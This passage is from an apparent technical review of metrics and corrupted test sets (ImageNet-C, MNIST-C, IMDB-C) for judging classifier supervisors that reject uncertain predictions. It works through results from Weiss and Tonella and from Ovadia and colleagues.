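In the results for handwritten digits, for example, the score is the maximum softmax value and the threshold allows 10% false alarms. On nominal images, the classifier's accuracy is 0.97. The supervisor accepts 88% of these images, supervised accuracy rounds to 1.00, and S₁ is 0.93. On corrupted images, supervision raises accuracy from 0.76 to 0.96, but the supervisor accepts only 49% of the images, so S₁ = 2 × 0.96 × 0.49 / (0.96 + 0.49) = 0.65.

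We can calculate false alarm rates for the test sets from the rounded figures in the published table, which does not list the rates. Of 100 nominal images, the classifier gets 97 right. The supervisor accepts 88 of those 97 and rejects 9, a false alarm rate of about 9%, close to the 10% allowed. Of 100 corrupted images, the classifier gets 76 right and 24 wrong. The supervisor accepts 49, of which about 47 are right and 2 wrong. It therefore rejects 29 of the 76 correct predictions, a false alarm rate of about 38%, and accepts 2 of the 24 wrong ones, or about 8%. Rounding in the table could shift the last two percentages by a point or two.

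So on corrupted digits the developer gets about four times as many false alarms as planned. In return, the system acts on 2 wrong predictions per 100 images instead of 24. The next table compares this threshold with the one for 1% false alarms and with having no supervisor. The first row and the last two columns are calculated from the same rounded results.

| On corrupted digits | Acceptance rate | Supervised accuracy | S₁ | False alarm rate | Errors accepted |
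|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0% | 100% |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 8% | 51% |
| Threshold for 10% false alarms | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 38% | 8% |

S₁ is highest with no supervisor, which makes it a poor guide to whether a system needs one or how strict it should be. The ranking changes with β, so that the threshold for 1% false alarms is best at β = 0.5 and the one for 10% is best at β = 0.25. Weiss and Tonella use S₁ mainly to compare different scores at the same allowed false alarm rate, where it makes more sense. Even then, a supervisor can raise its S₁ by accepting more errors along with more correct predictions, so S₁ is best read alongside its two components.

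### Grading over all thresholds

Researchers who compare scores often want a grade that does not depend on one threshold. The common grades of this kind measure different things. For example, suppose two classifiers each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. Classifier A is wrong at positions 4, 6, 8 and 10, and classifier B at positions 6 and 9.

| Measure | Better when | A | B |
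|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | higher | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | higher | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| AURC | lower | 0.218 | 0.086 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.16 | 0.07 |

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of errors caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. This area equals the pairwise probability used so far. The wrong prediction is more uncertain in 18 of A's 24 pairs and in 12 of B's 16, so both get 0.75 even though B makes fewer errors.

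To compute average precision, we rank the predictions from most to least uncertain. At each error, we note what share of the predictions so far are wrong, and then we average these shares. B's errors come second and fifth, which gives 1/2 and 2/5, for an average of 0.45. A's errors come first, third, fifth and seventh, which gives an average of 0.71. Average precision is high when most of the predictions that a supervisor would reject are wrong. With a random score, it roughly equals the error rate, so a less accurate classifier has a higher baseline.

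Weiss and Tonella recommend average precision over AUROC for grading a supervisor by itself, partly because wrong predictions are usually much rarer than correct ones. Many machine-learning researchers agree, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They analyse the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, and conclude that it is not generally better than AUROC when one class is rare. They also warn that it can favour improvements for subgroups in which the target cases are more common. Average precision is also hard to compare between nominal and corrupted inputs, because the value for a random score rises with the error rate, which goes from 3% to 24% in the digit example. A higher value on corrupted digits would therefore not be evidence that the score works better there.

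AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Coverage is the machine-learning name for the acceptance rate, and selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, or one minus supervised accuracy. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the risk for any loss function, so a misread stop sign could count for more than a misread parking sign. For N test inputs, AURC is calculated by taking the error rate among the k most confident predictions for each k from 1 to N, then averaging those N rates. B makes no errors in its five most confident predictions, and its error rates for k from 6 to 10 are 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 2/10. Its AURC is the sum of these rates divided by ten, or 0.086.

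B's AURC is less than half of A's, although their AUROC is the same, because B makes fewer errors. With a random score, the expected error rate among accepted predictions is the same at every acceptance rate, so AURC equals the classifier's overall error rate. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% then halves AURC from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the score is still useless. AURC is therefore reasonable for choosing a complete system but misleading for comparing scores.

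Some researchers subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking to remove the effect of accuracy. The result, called excess AURC, still differs between A (0.105) and B (0.055). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies that found the same dependence on accuracy.

Their main objection to AURC is that it gives very confident errors too much weight. When N predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error at position t adds (1/N)(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) to the AURC, a weight that *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also derives. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in first place weighs about 14 times as much as one in the middle. Suppose one classifier makes errors at positions 1 and 10 out of ten, and another at positions 5 and 6. Both have an accuracy of 0.8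 and an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has an AURC of 0.30 and the second 0.15.

Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It replaces the error rate among accepted inputs with the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Each error then counts equally at every acceptance rate that includes it, and the two classifiers just described both get 0.11. AUGRC is the share of inputs on which the system acts wrongly, averaged over all acceptance rates. With accuracy a, it satisfies

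AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The second term is the value for a perfect ranking, and the first grows as the ranking gets worse. The formula is for large test sets; with ten predictions, direct counting gives slightly higher values. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

The choice between AURC and AUGRC matters on real data. Traub and colleagues compared two scores on CIFAR-10, one from a classifier trained to abstain and one from Monte Carlo dropout. The first had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but AURC favoured the second because of a handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six datasets and 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

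A practical argument also favors AUGRC. A supervisor that accepts 90% of its inputs lets through an error in the middle of the ranking as well as one at the top. AURC gives the error at the top more weight only because it includes thresholds so strict that the system would rarely act. AUGRC still averages over those thresholds, but Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area when an application rules some of them out.

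Neither area alone shows whether a score has weakened on corrupted inputs, because both depend on accuracy. With the accuracies from the digit example, a score that ranked every wrong prediction above every correct one would have the smallest possible AUGRC, which is 0.0005 on nominal images and about sixty times higher, 0.029, on corrupted ones. AUROC does not depend on accuracy in this way, so it is better for this comparison.

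A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but Dang and colleagues point out that developers may not be able to find it. The same caution applies to DS-F1, which *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes for supervisors that use one score to detect unfamiliar inputs and another to detect errors. DS-F1 is the best F1 score over all pairs of thresholds on the test data, and developers who have never seen the corrupted inputs cannot find the best pair this way. To learn how a supervisor will behave in use, testers also have to fix the threshold beforehand and count the false alarms and missed errors.

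## How are the three kinds of test set built, and what can each reveal?

Researchers build a corrupted test set by running a program that adds noise, blur or some other disturbance to the inputs of a nominal test set. They keep the original labels, so these sets can be very large without any new labelling.

### Corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern for images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four families:

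- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within a severity. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud.

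CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), orders the images of each type from severity 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra type per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers can tune their methods without using the 15 test types, but some studies test on all 19 types.

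Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C*, a corrupted version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that were realistic, varied, hard for networks and easy for people. Some come from ImageNet-C, while others shift or rotate the digit, draw a zigzag across it, or reduce it to outlines. Each corruption has one severity, which they tuned to lower accuracy while leaving the digit readable.

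| Set | Original images | Types | Severities | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 | 15 | 5 | 3,750,000 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000 | 15 | 5 | 750,000 |
| MNIST-C | 10,000 | 15 | 1 | 150,000 |

Different test sets can share a name. *RECAP* (2026) applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to handwritten digits at five severities and also calls the result MNIST-C.

Weiss and Tonella created Fashion-MNIST-C for their study of test prioritization because there was no corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. It uses noise, blur and transformations like those in MNIST-C and adds flipped and turned pictures. According to Hugging Face's *Fashion-Mnist-C* page, most shoes in the original set point left, so a flipped shoe is unfamiliar to the classifier but still a shoe. The severity of most corruptions is random for each picture, so some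 changes are subtle and others drastic.

All these sets lose their value if the classifier has trained on the same corruptions. A network in Mu and Gilmer's tests classified 56% of shifted digits correctly, and 99% after further training on shifted digits. Training on 30 of the 31 corruptions raised average accuracy on the one left out only from 90.4% to 91.7%. A supervisor tested on corruptions the classifier has trained on could therefore look much safer than it would be with new ones.

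### Corrupted text

For text, Weiss and Tonella created IMDB-C from the film reviews mentioned earlier. Their program, documented on Ecosyste.ms' *corrupted-text* page, first collects the most common words from a body of text, such as the reviews themselves. It then chooses words at random and changes each in one of four ways:

1. Wrong autocompletion replaces the word with a common word that starts with the same three letters. If there is none, the program tries a wrong autocorrection instead.
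2. Wrong autocorrection replaces it with a common word only a few letter changes away.
3. An ill-chosen synonym comes from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings, without regard to context. This imitates word-by-word translation.
4. A typo replaces one letter with a random one.

The program changes each word at most once. The severity, a number above 0 and up to 1, is roughly the share of words it changes.

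In the sentence "A slow story, but the acting is great and the plot is never dull," autocompletion could turn "story" into "storm" and autocorrection could turn "great" into "treat". The synonym step could replace "plot" with "patch", as in a plot of land, and a typo could turn "dull" into "dulk". The result is "A slow storm, but the acting is treat and the patch is never dulk." Four of the 14 words have changed, which corresponds to a severity of about 0.3. In the documentation's example, a classifier's accuracy falls from 87% on unaltered reviews to 75% at severity 0.5 and 64% at severity 1.

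### Why not adversarial examples?

Adversarial attacks are another easy way to produce errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish robustness to these attacks from robustness to corruption. For a classifier f and an input x with label y, corruption robustness is the average probability of a correct prediction over corruptions c, E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability of a correct prediction over all changes δ smaller than a bound b, often written min P(f(x + δ) = y) with ‖δ‖ < b.

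Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on adversarial examples. Weiss and Tonella argue that this gave it an unfair advantage over scores that do not use the softmax output. Most attacks make the smallest change that produces an error, so they stop once a wrong class has a higher output than the right one. An output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) might become (0.48, 0.50, 0.02), which any softmax score marks as uncertain. DeepGini had scored above 98% with adversarial digits but scored 88% with corrupted digits, on a scale where random order gives about 50%.

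A stronger attack can reverse the advantage by continuing until the output is (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), for which the softmax scores indicate high confidence. Weiss and colleagues make this point about their own tests, in which the maximum softmax value separated adversarial from unaltered pictures with an AUROC of 0.79 for digits and 0.61 for clothing, while an autoencoder reached 0.95 and 0.80. The choice of attack therefore strongly affects which score performs best.

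Weiss and colleagues also had to leave adversarial inputs out of their tests of ensembles, because the attacks they used target a single model. Corrupted images do not depend on any model, so researchers can test every classifier and score on the same ones. A successful attack always causes an error, so an adversarial test cannot show whether a supervisor would also reject changed inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

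A system that may face attackers still needs adversarial tests, because they find different weaknesses from corruption tests. Mu and Gilmer found that three networks trained to resist attacks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on MNIST-C as an ordinary network. One of them classified only 10% of brightened digits correctly, the same as guessing.

### When a corruption changes the label

A corruption test counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label, which makes sense only if a person would still give the changed input that label. Mu and Gilmer checked this by looking through the images and found that most of an ordinary network's errors were on digits that people can easily read. The risk that the original label no longer fits is greater where severity varies widely, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, which they describe as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

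Whether a change is safe also depends on the classes. A shoe is still a shoe when its picture is turned upside down, but a 6 can become a 9. In the sample review, autocorrection could change "never dull" to "ever dull", which would turn praise for the plot into a complaint.

Corruptions that change or destroy an input's label distort a supervisor's score in two ways. If a 6 is turned upside down and the classifier labels it a 9 with a confidence of 0.99, the test records a very confident error, although a person would read it the same way. If noise has wiped out the digit, the supervisor should reject the input whatever the classifier predicts, but when the classifier happens to guess the original label, the test counts that rejection as a false alarm. A reasonable check is to have people label a sample at each severity without seeing the originals, and to treat severities at which they often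 fail as a separate test of unreadable inputs.

### What each test set isolates

A nominal test set measures how well the supervisor catches the classifier's ordinary errors. It can also show whether the threshold produces the planned false alarm rate. But a good classifier makes few errors for the supervisor to catch. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network misread only 78 of 10,000 unaltered digits, so a supervisor's AUROC for that network would depend on where it ranked those 78 images.

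A classifier makes many more errors on a fully corrupted test set than on unaltered inputs. Because every input in the set is corrupted, a supervisor gets no credit for telling altered inputs from unaltered ones. The set is therefore the right one for testing whether a supervisor can still choose which predictions to accept when inputs are corrupted. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses ImageNet-C to measure what share of the corrupted photographs a classifier can accept while matching its accuracy on unaltered ones.

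But a fully corrupted set is usually a mixture too, because it pools easy and hard corruptions. Mu and Gilmer's network was right on 98% of digits with shot noise, 67% of digits reduced to outlines and 56% of shifted digits. An uncertainty score that depended only on the type of corruption, with harder types scoring higher, would be useless for deciding which of two shifted digits is more likely to be misclassified. Yet we can calculate from the published accuracies that its AUROC over all 15 types together would be 0.79. Even a score that only separated shifted digits and outlines from everything else, by scoring them higher, would reach 0.73. The same can happen when a test pools five severities, so the AUROC should also be reported separately for each type and severity.

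A partly corrupted test set resembles real use, where only some inputs are degraded. At a fixed threshold, its results are easy to predict by adding the counts expected from the other two sets. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are corrupted and the digit supervisor's threshold is set for 1% false alarms. Based on the acceptance rates and accuracies given earlier, the supervisor accepts about 882 of the 900 unaltered images, of which 26 are misclassified, and 82 of the 100 corrupted ones, of which 12 are misclassified. The corrupted images make up a tenth of the set but account for almost a third of the accepted errors. An operator who expects a different share of corrupted images can repeat this calculation with that share.

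### How mixing changes the AUROC

The AUROC of a mixture also compares inputs from different parts, so it is not an average of the parts' AUROCs. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 1,000 nominal inputs and 60% accurate on 1,000 corrupted ones, and the uncertainty score is 0 for every nominal input and 1 for every corrupted one. All inputs within each half have the same score, so the AUROC of each half is 0.5.

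The mixture contains 50 + 400 = 450 wrong predictions and 950 + 600 = 1,550 correct ones, which form 697,500 pairs:

| Wrong prediction on | Correct prediction on | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nominal input | nominal input | 47,500 | ½ | 23,750 |
| corrupted input | corrupted input | 240,000 | ½ | 120,000 |
| corrupted input | nominal input | 380,000 | 1 | 380,000 |
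| nominal input | corrupted input | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |

The AUROC is 523,750 / 697,500, or about 0.75, although the score contains no information about which predictions are wrong within either half.

Rejecting all the corrupted inputs would raise accuracy from 77.5% to 95%. But the supervisor would then reject half of all inputs, including 600 correct predictions.

Mixing can also hide a good ranking. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.8 within each half, but the classifier is so overconfident on corrupted inputs that every corrupted input has a lower uncertainty score than every nominal one. The AUROC of the mixture is then (0.8 × 287,500 + 30,000) / 697,500, or 0.37, which is worse than chance. A system that could tell which inputs are corrupted could still use such a score by setting a separate threshold for each half.

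The size of the effect depends on the mixing ratio. With the same two accuracies and the same score, the results are:

| Share of corrupted inputs | Accuracy on the whole set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 62% | 0.54 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.50 |

Published mixtures differ widely in their ratio of nominal to corrupted inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) lists 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 19 corrupted copies of each, all at severity 3. A mixture of the two would be 95% corrupted, so it would behave almost like a fully corrupted set. Weiss and Tonella's prioritization study uses about equal numbers of nominal and corrupted inputs.

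Because the ratio in that study is known, we can calculate how much a score could gain by recognising corruption alone. Weiss and Tonella report the accuracy on the nominal set and on the mixture, so we can also calculate the accuracy on the corrupted half. The next table uses their measure of how early the errors appear when the inputs are sorted by uncertainty. We used their results to calculate the columns for the corrupted half, a score that only recognises corruption, and a perfect order.

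| Data | Accuracy, nominal | Accuracy, corrupted half | Score that only recognises corruption | Maximum softmax | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88% | 72% | 88% | 97% |
| Clothing | 90% | 54% | 66% | 72% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69% | 60% | 53% | 69% | 82% |

On the digits and CIFAR-10, the softmax score did far better than a perfect corruption detector would have. On clothing, it did only six points better, so we can infer little from the result on the mixed set about how well the score ranks predictions within the corrupted half. The distance-based surprise score reached 70% on the mixed digits, slightly less than a perfect corruption detector would have.

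Some tests deliberately score the supervisor on detecting corruption. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the supervisor is supposed to reject corrupted images as well as unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. This is a legitimate goal if the system must not act on degraded images at all, but the result does not show whether the supervisor can distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on those images.

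Studies tend to use two of the three kinds of test set. Weiss and Tonella tested nominal and fully corrupted inputs separately in their comparison of supervisors, and used nominal and partly corrupted sets in their prioritization study. Together the two studies cover all three kinds, but with different classifiers. Accuracy on corrupted digits was 76% in the first study and about 88% in the second, so their results do not show how one supervisor's performance declines from clean to mixed to fully corrupted inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) also tests its classifiers separately on clean, adversarial and corrupted images.

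Testing one supervisor on all three kinds of set would take no extra predictions, because testers can calculate the result for any mixture from the scores for the nominal and corrupted inputs. They should report the AUROC for each part as well as for the whole, and state the mixing ratio, since the figure for the whole means little without it. When they estimate the margin of error, they should also account for the fact that copies of the same image are not independent. The 750,000 images in CIFAR-10-C, for example, are made from only 10,000 originals.

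## Do the scores still separate right from wrong on corrupted images?

The most direct evidence comes from Weiss and Tonella, who ran the same supervisors on unaltered and corrupted versions of four image tasks. Their 2021 conference paper covered single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. For the 2022 journal version, they reran every experiment and added Flipout networks.

### Fifteen supervisors on four tasks

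The four tasks are handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. The traffic signs are the most realistic, since the pictures come from several sources, many are of poor quality, and some signs are much more common than others. For the first three tasks, Weiss and Tonella trained networks with published designs for 200 passes through the training data. For ImageNet they used eight pretrained networks from the EfficientNet family, which they could run with and without dropout but not as ensembles or Flipout networks.

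Weiss and Tonella computed three scores for single networks: the maximum softmax probability, the gap between the top two classes, and the entropy. For ensembles, dropout networks and Flipout networks, they computed four: the variation ratio, predictive entropy, mutual information and mean softmax. This gave 15 supervisors, or seven on ImageNet. Ensembles had up to 50 members, and dropout and Flipout networks made up to 100 passes per image. The comparison used 246 trained networks and more than 3 billion predictions. The corrupted digits came from MNIST-C, and the other tasks used the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich.

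The table uses the threshold that allows 10% false alarms on unaltered validation images. The score is the maximum softmax probability for single networks and the mean softmax for the rest. "Accepted" is the acceptance rate, and the ImageNet rows are averages over the eight networks.

| Task | Model | Unaltered: accuracy | Accepted | Supervised accuracy | Corrupted: accuracy | Accepted | Supervised accuracy |
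|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Single | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Digits | Dropout | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Digits | Ensemble | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Digits | Flipout | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
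| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipout | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs | Single | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Traffic signs | Dropout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Traffic signs | Ensemble | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Traffic signs | Flipout | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
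| ImageNet | Single | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Accuracy on accepted images is higher than accuracy on all images in every row. But half of the table says little about corruption.

### Two corrupted sets that were hardly harder

On CIFAR-10, the corrupted images were no harder than the originals, and three of the four model types were a percentage point more accurate on them. On traffic signs, accuracy fell by one or two points. The single network's accuracy on unaltered signs was 81% in Weiss and Tonella's 2021 experiments and 79% in the second round, so retraining the network changed its accuracy about as much as corrupting the images did. If a corruption barely affects the classifier, a supervisor's good result on the corrupted images only repeats its result on the unaltered ones.

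These corruptions can do more damage to CIFAR-10. In Weiss and Tonella's study of test prioritization, they lowered the classifier's accuracy by about nine points. Milder settings could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of many harmless corruptions and a few harmful ones. The results table gives only one figure for each corrupted set, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Predictions can change even when accuracy stays the same, so a tester who compares only accuracy would miss these changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tracked how corruption affects the answers of models that take both images and text. As severity rose, answers that had been right on the clean image lost more support, while some that had been wrong moved towards the correct option. The paper interprets the second effect as instability rather than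 improvement.

Testers should measure the classifier's accuracy for each corruption and severity before they test the supervisor. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports these accuracies on 100 ImageNet classes for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Accuracy fell from 72% at severity 1 to 20% at severity 5 with reduced contrast, but only from 77% to 49% with pixelation. With elastic stretching, accuracy was lower at severity 2 (67%) than at severity 3 (75%), so a higher severity is not always a harder test.

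*SwordBench* (2026) chose its corruptions by measuring how much each of 19 corruptions, at every severity, lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across versions of CLIP, so the benchmark uses those two at severity 4. It leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible at that level.

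In Weiss and Tonella's comparison, only digits and ImageNet pass this check. Accuracy fell by 21 points on digits and by 24 on ImageNet.

### The ranking weakened on digits but not on ImageNet

Accuracy on accepted images could be higher because the score still ranks images well or because the supervisor rejects more images. To tell these apart, we can extend the earlier calculation for digits to single networks on all four tasks. The results are accurate to within a few points.

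| Task and threshold | Unaltered: false alarm rate | Errors caught | Corrupted: false alarm rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1% | 2% | too few errors to say | 8% | 49% |
| Digits, 10% | 9% | over 80% | 38% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 10% | 49% | 11% | 50% |
| Traffic signs, 10% | 10% | 86% | 13% | 90% |
| ImageNet, 1% | 1% | 16% | 4% | 38% |
| ImageNet, 10% | 10% | 51% | 19% | 73% |

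With the threshold fixed, the supervisor caught a larger share of the errors on corrupted photographs than on unaltered ones, but it also raised more false alarms. Corruption evidently made the networks less confident in both right and wrong predictions.

A fair comparison of how well the scores separate right from wrong needs equal false alarm rates. On unaltered digits, the supervisor caught more than 80% of the errors at a false alarm rate of about 9%. On corrupted digits, it caught only about half of them at 8%, so the score had become clearly worse at separating right from wrong. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the supervisor caught 38% of errors at a 4% false alarm rate and 73% at 19%. A straight line between these two measurements gives just over half caught at 10%, about the same as on unaltered photographs.

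The ImageNet result may overstate how well the score works. The corrupted set pools several kinds of damage, so a score can do well partly by being higher for the most badly damaged images, as shown above for mixtures. Still, the simplest available score separated right from wrong about as well as before, even though accuracy had fallen by 24 points.

### Which scores did best

No supervisor performed best in every case. Weiss and Tonella ranked the supervisors by S₁, the harmonic mean of supervised accuracy and acceptance rate, and averaged the ranks over three thresholds and over the unaltered and corrupted sets. The table shows a selection of these average ranks. Rank 1 is best, out of 15 for the first three tasks and out of seven for ImageNet.

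| Model and score | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | These three together | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, maximum softmax | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Single, gap | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Dropout, mean softmax | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble, variation ratio | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | – |
| Ensemble, mean softmax | 9.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 | – |
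| Flipout, mean softmax | 11.0 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 12.3 | – |

Weiss and Tonella conclude that ensembles are the best choice if there is enough computing power, ideally with the variation ratio. Their evidence for preferring ensembles comes mainly from CIFAR-10, where the ensemble was four points more accurate than a single network even without a supervisor. On corrupted digits, an ensemble of 50 networks with mean softmax did no better than a single network.

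The variation ratio's lead comes partly from how S₁ is calculated. On unaltered digits, the published figures imply that the ensemble had a false alarm rate of about 4% with the variation ratio and 9% with mean softmax, although the threshold was meant to allow 10%. On traffic signs, the rates were about 8% with the variation ratio and 17% with mean softmax. The variation ratio therefore rejected fewer images, and accepting more images counts towards S₁. On corrupted digits, its S₁ was 0.76, against 0.63 for mean softmax, yet it let through about six errors per 100 images, against two for mean softmax. On CIFAR-10, where both accepted 83% of the images, the variation ratio had no advantage.

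The more elaborate scores from information theory were not worth their added complexity. On corrupted ImageNet photographs with dropout, mutual information and mean softmax both rejected a little over a fifth of the correct predictions at the 10% threshold, but mutual information caught about 62% of the errors and mean softmax 75%.

Flipout came last on every task. Weiss and Tonella advise against simply swapping Flipout layers into an existing design, which some tutorials suggest, but they do not generalize Flipout's poor results to all Bayesian networks. Making only a few layers probabilistic fixed the training problems described earlier.

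Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 dropout passes or ensemble members gave nearly the same supervised accuracy as the largest numbers they tested. Their published curves show this only for mean softmax on unaltered images. They report similar behaviour for the other scores except the variation ratio, which needs more members because it changes in coarse steps. They also trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Higher rates did not improve the scores, and very high rates made them worse.

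### What "always effective" promises

Weiss and Tonella's first guideline, that a supervisor is "always effective", holds in all their tests. To see how much it promises, let a be the classifier's accuracy on all inputs, A its accuracy on accepted inputs, r the share of inputs that the supervisor rejects, and b the accuracy on those rejected inputs. Then a = (1 − r)A + rb, which rearranges to

A − a = r / (1 − r) · (a − b).

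The gain is positive whenever rejected predictions are right less often than average. A supervisor that rejects at random gains nothing, and any score whose high values are even somewhat linked to errors passes the test. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, using mutual information at the 1% threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 52% while accepting 93% of the images. That counts as effective, although almost half of the accepted predictions were wrong.

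The formula also gives the largest possible gain, a · r / (1 − r), which occurs when every rejected prediction is wrong and b is 0. The maximum softmax probability at the 1% threshold rejected 21% of the corrupted ImageNet photographs and raised accuracy by 11 points, out of a possible 13. Only about one in eleven rejected predictions was right, so this supervisor did much better than the guideline requires.

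"Always" is a strong word for a result on four datasets, two of which barely tested it. Weiss and Tonella write that no study can fully generalize to unseen conditions, and their last guideline is that developers should keep monitoring and adapting the supervisor.

### What happens as severity rises

An earlier study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), shows how the scores change with severity, which Weiss and Tonella's corrupted sets do not. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of corruption at five severities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, producing 80 corrupted versions of each. They compared a single network, the same network after temperature scaling, dropout with 128 passes, ensembles of ten networks, and several Bayesian networks.

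Their main measures concern calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The table gives the median over the 80 corrupted versions and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
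|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew more severe. Temperature scaling, which Ovadia and colleagues fitted on unaltered images, worked well for mild corruption but lost much of its benefit as severity rose. Ensembles held up best. To check whether this was only because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this did not improve its results on moderately or severely corrupted images. Five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit, fewer than the 20 that Weiss and Tonella recommend. However, Ovadia and colleagues measured the quality of the probabilities,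 not supervised accuracy.

A poorly calibrated model can still rank its predictions well, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a supervisor would fail. Ovadia and colleagues address this more directly by plotting accuracy among predictions above each confidence level. For moderately blurred images, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than the single network at high confidence, which would benefit a supervisor that accepts only confident predictions.

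They also found that results on handwritten digits poorly predict results on other data. A carefully tuned Flipout network had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits but by far the best probabilities when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better, and the researchers could not get this type of network to work well on ImageNet. Weiss and Tonella used Flipout networks without such tuning and found that they performed poorly even on digits.

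### Newer networks

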